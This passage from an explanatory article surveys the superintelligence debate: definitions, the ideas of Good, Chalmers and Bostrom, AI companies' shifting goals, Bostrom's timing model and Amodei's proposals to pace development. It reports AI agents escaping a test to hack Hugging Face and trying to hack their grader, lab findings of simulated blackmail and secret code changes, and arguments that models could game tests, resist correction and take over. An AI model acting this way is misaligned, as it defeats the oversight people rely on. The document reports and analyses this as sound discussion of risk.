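# Superintelligence risk: what experts and the public think, and the debate over whether to build it

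## What superintelligence means and how it became a goal

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that would far outperform the best human minds at nearly all cognitive tasks. Several leading AI companies say they intend to build it, and some of their employees say publicly that it could kill everyone. Researchers, executives, legislators and the public disagree about whether anyone should build it, how fast, and under whose supervision. According to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), US Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a law by December 2026 that would ban superintelligence permanently.

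### The terms, and why their edges matter

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Superintelligence means AI some way beyond that level. Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time and the companies that train it, so the models it covers change as better ones appear. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems that act against their interests. Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research faster.

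AGI and superintelligence have no agreed definitions. OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT, defined AGI in its 2018 Charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank that campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, defines superintelligence by cognitive tasks instead, but its wording varies. FLI's own announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines it as AI that can outperform "all humans at most cognitive tasks". The preamble to FLI's public statement, which *New statement calls for not building superintelligence* reproduces, describes systems that "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", a much harder standard to meet.

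OpenAI's definition is about jobs, so it can be tested by giving a machine paid work and counting how much of the output is usable. In autumn 2025, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported one such test, in which the best AI agent completed 2.5% of the projects. That figure is far too old to describe current systems, but it is the right type of evidence for a definition based on work. FLI's definition has no obvious test, because nobody has a list of essentially all cognitive tasks. Taken literally, the definition would also exclude a machine if even one human still beat it at enough of those tasks.

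A system could therefore meet one definition but not the other. Suppose software did the work of accountants, programmers and most other professions better than the typical practitioner, but fell short of the best mathematicians and negotiators. OpenAI could reasonably call it AGI, but it would not be superintelligence under FLI's definition, and a law that used FLI's wording would not cover it. Conversely, a system that beat everyone at every cognitive task but could not do physical work might fail OpenAI's test, because a lot of economically valuable work is physical.

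OpenAI has also defined AGI more loosely, as "generally smarter than humans", in *Our vision for the future of AGI*, with no mention of the economy. Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, sets a higher bar for AGI than most people would. In *Keep the Future Human*, he asks readers to imagine the ten most competent people they know of combined into one tireless worker who earns less than the minimum wage. He thinks superintelligence is beyond imagining, because it would perform feats that no human or group of humans could. News reports often set a lower bar than any of these. The Associated Press applies "superintelligence" to models that "exceed human-level intelligence", which could mean a narrow lead over an average person.

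Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that an AI need not match every human ability to become very useful or very dangerous: "it just needs to surpass enough of them" (quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). If he is right, a system could become dangerous before it met any of these definitions of superintelligence, and a rule that applied only once it met one would come too late.

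### Why some researchers expect control to be hard

Developers train a modern AI system on data and reward it for good results rather than writing its goals line by line. They cannot yet reliably tell what goals the finished system will pursue by inspecting it, so they have to infer them from its behaviour in tests. But a system that can recognise a test might behave well there and differently afterwards. If its goal has come out slightly wrong, resisting correction would serve that goal, even though nobody had built in hostility or a fear of death, because almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that stays switched on and has more money, computing power and influence. People can step in to stop a weak system, but they could fail to stop one that plans, persuades and breaks into computers better than they do. *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* compares this with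 the position of other animals, which lose whenever their interests conflict with those of humans.

Work on this problem is called alignment, which means making AI systems behave as people intend. Some steps of the argument have evidence. Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* lists conduct that the AI company Anthropic found when it tested frontier models in controlled scenarios, including simulated blackmail and secret changes to code. The company presents these as early warning signs from experiments, which is fair. They show that training can go wrong, but leave open whether a much stronger system would defeat attempts to fix it. OpenAI accepts that present methods will not be enough. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* proposes developing new alignment techniques as models grow more powerful, and using AI to help people check the work of other AI. Yann LeCun, a prominent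 AI researcher, rejects the basis of the argument. He denies that intelligent machines would have any drive to preserve themselves, and, according to The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*, he regards today's large language models as a technological dead end.

### From a 1965 paper to a company goal

Worry about superintelligence predates the AI industry. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes Alan Turing's 1951 warning that a thinking machine might think more intelligently than people do. Turing added that even if people kept such machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", humans should feel humbled as a species.

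I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codes, described how machines might reach superintelligence in a paper he wrote in 1965. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. People often quote Good's conclusion that this machine would be the last invention humanity need ever make, but they sometimes drop his condition, preserved in an extract on Bookmate, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Both sides of the present dispute can find support in the paper, because it also opens with the claim that human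 survival depends on building the machine early.

The philosopher David Chalmers later laid the reasoning out step by step. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, argued that there will be AI at human level, that AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human will follow soon after, and that AI as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse will follow soon after that. The last step leans on Good's loop. Chalmers kept a separate argument about speed apart from it. If each generation of machines takes two years of its own working time to build a successor that runs twice as fast, the calendar time per generation is two years, then one, then six months, and

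$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4 \text{ years}$$

for infinitely many generations. Physics rules out the infinity, as Chalmers says, but the physical limits may lie far above the human brain.

This argument can be disputed at several points. Chalmers grants that it treats intelligence as a quantity that can be compared between systems, and that a critic might deny there is any such single thing. He also qualifies every step with "absent defeaters", meaning disasters, a lack of desire to go on, or active prevention. Much of today's debate is about whether to actively prevent superintelligence. Predictions of when it will arrive have a poor record; Good, for example, predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000.

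Chalmers also reports that academics mostly ignored Good's article, and that the idea lived on in internet forums, popular books and independent workshops. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, did more than anyone to spread it beyond those circles with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He defined superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The book covers the paths that might lead to such a system, then the dangers, then strategies for dealing with them, according to a journal review by Brundage (2015). Bostrom's central claim was that a superintelligence would be hard to control and might take over the world to accomplish whatever goals it had.

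By then companies were already pursuing general AI. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman had founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build general-purpose learning systems. Google bought it for $400 million in 2014, and according to *Superintelligence FAQ*, DeepMind made Google promise to set up an AI ethics board.

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk among its founders (index.vn, *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*). The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) describes its fairly open initial aim as finding out how AI could best serve humanity, and contrasts that with the new Charter of April 2018, in which OpenAI committed itself to trying to build AGI directly. That same month Clark (2018), then the company's strategy and communications director, told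 Congress that the goal was to ensure that powerful AI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI now treated building AGI and making it safe as one mission. In the Charter, it argued that a group that wanted to influence AGI's effects had to be at the cutting edge itself, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient".

An obvious weakness of that reasoning is that every competitor can use it. OpenAI wrote that it feared a late-stage race to AGI "without time for adequate safety precautions", and pledged to stop competing with, and start helping, any careful project that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

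ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, made a general-purpose AI system available to the public and gave rival firms a commercial reason to hurry. In 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook, gathered its AI teams into a unit called Meta Superintelligence Labs, using a term from Good's and Bostrom's area of philosophy. A researcher who signed FLI's statement wrote in Asia Times that superintelligence was a strategic goal set by a privileged few and backed by hundreds of billions of dollars.

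OpenAI's language also shifted. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) keeps the mission of making AGI benefit everyone but worries more about whether power will be held by a handful of companies that control superintelligence or by people at large. By index.vn's count, the term AGI appears 12 times in the Charter and twice in Altman's text. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) likewise finds less emphasis on AGI and more on power. Altman does not repeat the pledge to stop and assist a rival. Instead, he expects periods when OpenAI must work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further.

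AI companies now include Good's loop in their planning. In *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI says it expects AI doing AI research to determine the pace of progress "within the next few years". Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded with an emphasis on safety, wrote in June 2026 that full recursive self-improvement might raise the risk of humans losing control, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Why Did Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resign?*. Neither company claims to have achieved full recursive self-improvement.

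### How the argument reached general news in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing for cybersecurity skills had broken into Hugging Face, a company whose platform many developers use to share AI models. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. The test was supposed to be isolated. Within weeks Anthropic and Meta acknowledged that their systems had also carried out hacks. *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (Nairametrics, 2026) reports that a configuration error had given Anthropic's models internet access.

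How much these events prove is debatable. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, Newport blames the people involved. He argues that OpenAI was desperate for a good result on a hacking test and behaved negligently, much like a firm that releases experimental driverless cars onto a motorway. His reading is compatible with the more alarming one, since the companies were careless and their systems also did harmful things that nobody had asked for. But people could still shut those systems down, so this was a failure of containment and not yet a full loss of control.

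On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He had also worked at OpenAI, and he wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reported that the post had more than 125 million views. Coxon left after four months, two months before his shares would have started to vest, so it is hard to dismiss his warning as an attempt to talk up the company's value. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but he feared what the pressure to race would do later.

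Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans at more than 10% "within the next decade" and said the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Hubinger's figure was his own estimate, whereas Coxon had written, without giving a probability, that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, about four years away. Newsbeast's *Οι προειδοποιήσεις για την εκτός ελέγχου ΑΙ* (2026), citing Forbes, reports that Hubinger added in a later post that today's models pose a low risk. He was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, which he said was moving faster than Anthropic had expected.

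SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that by 12 September, Vox had run the headline "The week the AI freakout went mainstream", and the heads of several AI companies had come out in favor of slowing AI development. On 3 September, before Coxon resigned, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause frontier development. They formally unveiled it on 23 September. When a reporter asked President Trump on 11 September whether extinction concerned him, he said that it did not and that he worried about failing to "win AI". Soon afterwards, according to SmarterArticles, he was calling fears of extinction a hoax.

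### Four positions

Some people want superintelligence, or the race towards it, to go ahead quickly, either because it could bring cures and prosperity or, as President Trump argues, because the country must not fall behind its rivals. Others would build it slowly and under outside checks. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-authors want to spread the work over perhaps a decade, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). A third group would not build it unless the risks can first be removed, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a treaty to that end. Critics such as Newport think superintelligence is a fantasy and the wrong subject to focus on, and that pursuing it does real damage now.

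They part on these questions:

- How likely is a catastrophe, over what period, and how much weight can anyone's estimate bear?
- Can developers learn to control such a system before they build it, or only by building systems close to it?
- Is superintelligence near enough, or even coherent enough, to deserve priority over harms that AI does now?
- What does the public want, and does the answer survive a change in the wording of the question?
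- If one company or country stops, do the others stop too, or do they take the lead?
- Who should decide, and what would they have to see before they let the work go on?

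## The case for building it soon

People who want superintelligence soon argue that a year's delay would lead to deaths, just as a reckless launch might. People keep dying of diseases that nobody can cure, and the number of trained researchers limits how fast research can move. If a machine outperformed the best researchers, its owners could run thousands of copies of it at once.

### Cures, cheap energy and a helper for everyone

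Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argues mainly that AI would speed up science. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) asks what would follow if AI let people do "a decade's worth of research in a year, or a month". He says robots could build more robots, and automated data centres could bring the cost of intelligence closer to that of electricity. He expects intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. He grants that whole classes of jobs will disappear, but thinks the world will grow rich quickly enough to afford policies that nobody could seriously consider before.

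Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, is more specific about medicine. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), he reports that a Microsoft system solved 85% of the diagnostic puzzles that the *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes, while human doctors reach about 20% at best. He also predicts cheap and abundant renewable power before 2040, and an AI companion for everyone who wants one. Microsoft produced the diagnostic result itself, using written cases. The result is some evidence for better diagnosis, but a correct diagnosis helps a patient only if a treatment exists.

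Mark Zuckerberg puts personal freedom ahead of abundance. In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, which he wrote in July 2025, he imagines everyone having a superintelligence that knows them well, perhaps through glasses that see and hear what they do. He contrasts this with the plans of unnamed others in the industry, who he says would automate all valuable work centrally and leave humanity living on a "dole". Meta sells smart glasses, so the vision suits its business. Zuckerberg mentions "novel safety concerns" and promises to be careful about what Meta releases openly, but he doesn't say what the concerns are.

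The moral claim behind these essays predates them. In "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, wrote that slowing AI would cost lives and called the deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder".

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, used a milder version of this argument against the Sanders–Casar bill the day it was announced. In *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation, Competitiveness* (2026), ITIF president Daniel Castro argues that AI's benefits are "already tangible, while many of the most dire risks remain speculative". He wants safety research to proceed alongside development and says a ban would give China an advantage.

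Castro's comparison is uneven. The tangible benefits come from AI that already exists, whereas a cure for ageing is as speculative as a catastrophe, because both require a machine far beyond today's. But he has a fair point about the bill's scope. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence to include systems that merely match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and it would also pause advanced AI development until a new regulator is running. The bill would therefore also delay some nearer and less exotic benefits.

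A harder objection is that specialised systems might deliver the cures without anyone building a general superintelligence. Suleyman partly agrees. His "humanist" version consists mostly of systems for particular fields, with limits on their autonomy, because he thinks people could contain those more easily. He writes that nobody he has met has a reassuring answer to how to keep a constantly self-improving system safe. He also said that accelerating at all costs "would just be a crazy suicide mission" (Albergotti, 2025, *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*). He is an awkward ally for people who want to build superintelligence soon, because his plan promises much the same benefits and, if it works, removes a large part of the reason for building the general system.

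Altman would presumably reply that the largest gains come from using AI to speed up AI research, which a medical system can't do. Bostrom, whose argument for speed comes below, doubts that AI short of AGI would cut death rates quickly, since new treatments need clinical trials and then years to reach most of the world. That seems right, but the same obstacles would slow a superintelligence's cures.

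### How OpenAI's account of the goal changed

OpenAI has publicly explained what it is trying to build, and why, since its first day. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) said it was hard to fathom how much human-level AI could help society, and "equally hard to imagine" how much it could harm it. The founders wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", according to the text Conn (2015) copied that day in *OpenAI Announced*. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quotes the same words. By June 2026, the version on OpenAI's site read "as possible", without "safely". One changed word doesn't support a large conclusion, but anyone who quotes the current page as the 2015 text is quoting an edited version.

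In May 2023, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* argued for building superintelligence because the world would be much better for it and because it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult to stop" its development. According to a repost, *Open AI’s Statement on the Governance of Superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI argued that stopping it would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Superintelligence* (2023) found that OpenAI's blog had not used the word "superintelligence" before that year.

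Two months later Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on aligning superintelligence, wrote on the company's blog that superintelligence could lead to "the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction". They added that they had no solution for controlling such a system (The Washington Times, 2023).

| Text | What it promises | What it says of extinction or loss of control | Choice or inevitable? |
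|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2015 | AI that benefits humanity as a whole, with no need to make a profit | Names neither; warns of damage to society | Human-level AI is a matter of when; OpenAI hopes to be ready |
| OpenAI, April 2018 | AGI that benefits everyone | Names neither; fears a race with no time for safety | OpenAI will try to build AGI, but would step aside for a careful rival |
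| OpenAI, February 2023 | Abundance, faster growth, new science | Will "operate as if these risks are existential" | OpenAI could change its plans for releasing models if the dangers grow |
| OpenAI, May and July 2023 | A better world than anyone can now imagine | Names both extinction and disempowerment (July) | Stopping is risky and may be impossible (May) |
| Altman, June 2025 | "Intelligence too cheap to meter" | Names neither; says the industry must solve alignment | "The takeoff has started" |
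| Altman, April 2026 | Prosperity for all, with AGI in as many hands as possible | Names neither; promises to prevent "catastrophic harm" | People can choose who holds the power; work may have to wait for safety |

In 2023, OpenAI researchers Sutskever and Leike warned plainly of human extinction, but neither of Altman's later essays mentions it. This is partly because Sutskever and Leike were explaining why the problem needed a research team, while Altman was writing for a general audience. OpenAI has not disowned the worry. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* lists misaligned AI as one of three broad kinds of failure.

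Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, a commentary on Altman's 2025 essay, complains that Altman is trying to persuade readers that things will be fine when by default they will not be. Altman does address this risk by proposing to solve alignment first and then spread superintelligence widely. But in his account the building has already begun, so his plan requires solving alignment before sharing the technology but not before creating it.

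OpenAI's case for inevitability also relies on trends that OpenAI helped to cause. Two of its reasons in May 2023 were that the cost of building superintelligence falls every year and that more and more groups are trying to build it. Both are true partly because companies like OpenAI showed that the methods worked and could make money. The usual reply is that one company's restraint wouldn't stop the others. In July 2026, according to Fortune (2026), Altman told an interviewer that he had begun to think about what comes after superintelligence.

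### Bostrom's comparison with surgery

The most careful argument for building superintelligence soon comes from Bostrom, whose 2014 book warned of its dangers. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), he argues that humanity is like a patient with severe heart disease, who may die in surgery but will certainly die of the disease without it. He rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette because someone who refuses to play roulette is safe. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks a superintelligence that did what people wanted could cure most of what kills them, including ageing.

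He counts only the interests of people who are already alive, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. Take a woman who can expect 40 more years without superintelligence and 1,000 with it, and let $p$ be the chance that launching it kills everyone at once. Launching it now gives her a longer expected life than never launching it if

$$(1-p)\times 1000 > 40, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad p < 0.96.$$

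The gamble breaks even at a 96% risk of death. Bostrom assumes a lifespan of 1,400 years, roughly the average if people always kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, and gets a break-even risk of 97%.

The result depends heavily on valuing a year of life nine centuries from now as much as next year. Suppose that she values each year 3% less than the year before, a rate that Bostrom calls medium, and that her yearly risk of death is constant in each case. The break-even risk then falls to about 44%. If life after the launch were also twice as good, it would rise to about 72%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to her life, the break-even risk would be 33% with no discounting. Even so, Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%, which alarmed so many people in September 2026, could be right and the gamble would still be worth taking on any of these assumptions.

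### What waiting can buy

All of those figures compare launching now with never launching. A patient can also postpone an operation until the surgeons improve. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and safety research cuts it by a fifth every year. In Bostrom's basic timing model, the wait that gives people the longest expected lives is

$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\left(\frac{p_0(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right),$$

where $p_0$ is the starting risk, $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (here 1/40 and 1/1000), and $r$ is the continuous rate at which the risk falls (here $-\ln 0.8$, or about 0.22). The answer is about 3.3 years, by which time the risk has halved to roughly 10%. Expected life rises from 800 years with an immediate launch to about 836. A ten-year wait would cut the risk to about 2%, but expected life would drop to 771 years, because more than a fifth of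 the people now alive would have died before the launch.

That last step overstates the deaths. Bostrom's model assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, the constant rate that would give them another 40 years of life on average. But real deaths cluster in old age, and his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.8% of the world's population. With 0.8% in the formula, the best wait grows to about eight and a half years, which still fits Bostrom's broad conclusion that the best delay is usually a single-digit number of years. But the accepted risk of killing everyone at launch falls substantially, from 10% to about 3%.

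The wait in his results is longest when safety research makes steady but fairly slow progress. If the research works very quickly, nobody needs to wait long, and if it hardly works at all, waiting gains little. (If the risk is extremely high and research does nothing to reduce it, the best choice is never to launch.)

Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety progress is steady. Researchers can now study only systems weaker than AGI. Once AGI exists, they could study it directly and use its help, so he expects a burst of safety progress in the first weeks or months, followed by diminishing returns. He therefore advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly until AGI exists, then pausing for some months or a few years before deploying it fully.

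This is Bostrom's real disagreement with more cautious people. His plan assumes that developers can safely hold a finished AGI in the laboratory while they study it, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were being tested at the time. He also models safety tests that a system with a 20% chance of causing catastrophe fails a fifth of the time, but a system that recognised the tests and behaved well in them would fail less often. Bostrom concedes that such tests would mostly separate "clearly terrible" systems from "not obviously terrible" ones, but argues that using test results to set the launch date is still better than fixing it in advance, provided the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

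He is also wary of pauses in practice. If one came too early, people might refuse another later, when it would do more good. It could push the work into military programmes or towards less careful developers. Computer hardware would keep improving during a pause, so ending it might bring a sudden and more dangerous jump in AI capabilities. A temporary halt might also become a permanent ban. He prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead to take precautions, because it ends automatically when a rival catches up. But he says any such lead is now a few months at most, which may be shorter than the pause his model implies.

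### Future generations and people who never agreed

Extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing, and Bostrom's calculation leaves those people out. Including them changes the answer a great deal. Suppose that, if the launch went well, future generations would live a hundred times as many years in total as the people alive today. If the risk kept falling by a fifth every year and nothing else threatened those generations, the best wait in the example above would be between 26 and 30 years, depending on the death rate used, and the risk at launch would be below 0.1%. Bostrom acknowledges the point and cites his 2003 paper as showing that even very long delays can be best when future people count.

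Supporters of building it soon can question both assumptions in that example. Bostrom expects safety research to slow down after the easy gains, and the risk from other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, accumulates during a delay. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighed these dangers against the risk from AI and was surprised how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole. He also found that actors who cared only about their own survival should accept even more risk, which worried him.

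The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the acceleration that he finds in Bostrom's paper "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A reader in the online discussion of the paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, complained that people would remember the surgery analogy and forget the qualifications. Bostrom replied that he doesn't claim the person-affecting view is correct, only that it may be part of a more plausible view. He also warns in the paper's preface that finding the best date overall would require factors he has left out. Anyone who cites the 97% figure as a level of risk that society should accept is ignoring these large concessions.

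Consent is a harder problem. A heart patient agrees to surgery and risks only their own life, whereas a few companies building superintelligence would risk everyone's, whether or not people agreed. Average life expectancy hides this problem. In the example with 40 and 1,000 years, a launch that was certain to kill 95% of humanity and let the other 5% live for 1,000 years would raise the average from 40 years to 50. Bostrom's basic model would count that as an improvement, since he allows his risk figure to stand for the share of people expected to die, but hardly anyone would call such an operation a success. He also notes that few people would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once, which suggests that many might well refuse his gamble if asked.

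Bostrom does not discuss consent separately, but his paper suggests a reply. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so an early launch generally suits them better than it suits the young and comfortable. Delay therefore also imposes a risk of death on people who did not choose it. A dying woman who would gladly take the gamble can't take it alone, and under a ban, others make the decision for her. This is a good argument against treating delay as neutral, but it doesn't give the companies the right to decide, because societies normally settle conflicts of interest between the old and the young through politics.

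In his 2026 principles, Altman wrote that key decisions about AI should be made through democratic processes and not only by AI companies. He did not say whether the decision to build superintelligence at all is one of them.

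## The case for building it slowly and under outside checks

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hopes for the same cures as Altman and Bostrom. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He also thinks that people could lose control of AI, yet he runs one of the companies closest to building superintelligence. He defends this by arguing that powerful AI is coming whether or not Anthropic takes part. If careful developers stayed out, he says, the world would lose the benefits or authoritarian governments would get the technology first, and no frontier company would show that a cautious developer can also succeed commercially.

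Amodei calls this strategy a "race to the top" and explains how it is supposed to work in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026. Many recruits choose Anthropic because they admire one of its safety practices. Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is believable, although the evidence is his own recollection. He admits that the strategy has a drawback, because a company influences its rivals most when it leads, and a company in the lead speeds up the whole field. In a footnote, he concedes that the strategy still works from behind, though less powerfully. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* responds that if Anthropic can improve its rivals' behaviour from second place, it has less excuse for pushing the frontier forward itself.

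For years this was an argument for building carefully at whatever speed competition set. By September 2026 Amodei had decided that the industry also needed to slow down, for two reasons. First, he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, the agents that broke into Hugging Face had attacked targets nobody gave them and tried to hack the program that graded their work. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents that is more capable but no better aligned could take over much of the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

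### A thousand employees ask for a brake

The idea of slowing down had spread through the industry over the summer. On 4 June two senior Anthropic staff, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, called for a globally coordinated agreement to pause or slow the development of new frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). *Anthropic self-improvement, pause*, by the software developer Manton Reece (2026), quotes a more guarded sentence from their post, which said only that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development. Days later Altman and Pachocki proposed an international body that could slow development when safety work needed to catch up. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* points out that they also listed an automated AI researcher among OpenAI's goals.

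On 28 July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Their reason was a "real risk" that capabilities accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the systems, according to 6abc's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Amodei and several other Anthropic founders, Pachocki of OpenAI, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. The blogger Simon Willison later counted 1,324 names. The official OpenAI and Anthropic accounts also endorsed the letter,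 according to Fist and Khan, policy researchers at the Institute for Progress.

The letter's signers asked for "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026) because somebody might need to slow down later, but signing did not commit them to slowing down. Mowshowitz argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that preparation should start early, because if companies and governments have not laid the groundwork by the time they need to slow down, they will either fail to coordinate or have to use much worse methods.

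The word "pacing" also covers very different speeds. Dean Ball, who signed the letter, wrote that he and most signatories he knows want only a temporary slowdown, which would still leave progress "much faster than even today's rate" (quoted in Zvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*). The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* instead defines pacing as controlling when AI above a given capability level arrives in a given jurisdiction. Its authors had just published a plan for an international effort to do that. Someone who wants progress to double in speed and someone who wants superintelligence to take another decade could both have signed the letter sincerely.

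### Amodei's three steps

In his essay of 12 September, Amodei described pacing as companies taking enough time to align and safeguard their models, with outsiders confirming that they had done so. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

Amodei would start by placing independent evaluators inside every frontier company, with roughly the same access as an employee. They would check whether the company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. He borrows the idea from banking, where regulators sometimes station supervisors among a bank's own staff. He puts the evaluators first because a promise to go slowly is hard to verify from outside, and rivals are unlikely to rely on it without verification.

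Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the obstacle. Each company may prefer that all of them slow down, but each does better by racing whatever the others do, because racing wins the lead if they slow down and avoids falling behind if they don't. Inspectors could help by letting each company slow down on the condition that it can see others doing the same. Competition law also gets in the way, since it generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei says that some useful kinds of coordination would therefore need government support. Because laws take time, he wants companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps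 to pace AI development*.

Finally, the United States and other democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance. Amodei would meanwhile keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. He also wants stronger protection against the theft of models and against unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on another model's output. He is therefore asking China to accept both restraint and a lasting disadvantage. The newsletter writer Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* described the proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI.

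### What an extra year or two could buy

Amodei writes that alignment research could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gained "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. In the example from Bostrom's timing model, the risk starts at 20% and falls by a fifth each year, so two more years would bring it down to about 13%, which few people would call a great reduction. To reach 5% in two years, researchers would have to halve the risk every year.

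Amodei has a reason to expect faster progress than in that example. He thinks slowing down made little sense when campaigners first proposed a pause in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to deceive or scheme, and studying them would have been like learning human psychology from bacteria. Today's models, he says, are "an almost endless gold mine of insight". Amodei would slow down now, whereas Bostrom would save the pause until AGI exists. But the same argument could be used to put off the slowdown again, because next year's models will offer more insight than this year's.

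His November essay turns the slowdown into rules. He proposes that US law require:

- risk assessments before a company trains a frontier model or uses it internally;
- tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders, with a power to block unsafe models;
- embedded evaluators;
- a speed limit on recursive self-improvement;
- safety thresholds that companies must meet before advancing further.

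Amodei says a federal law of this kind should set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. The speed limit might be a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, which Amodei says could lengthen over time (The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026)).

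A variation on Chalmers's series shows how much the length matters. Suppose that the next generation of AI takes 120 days to build and that each later generation takes half as long as the one before. If every new model must also wait $w$ days before it can help with the next, then $n$ generations take

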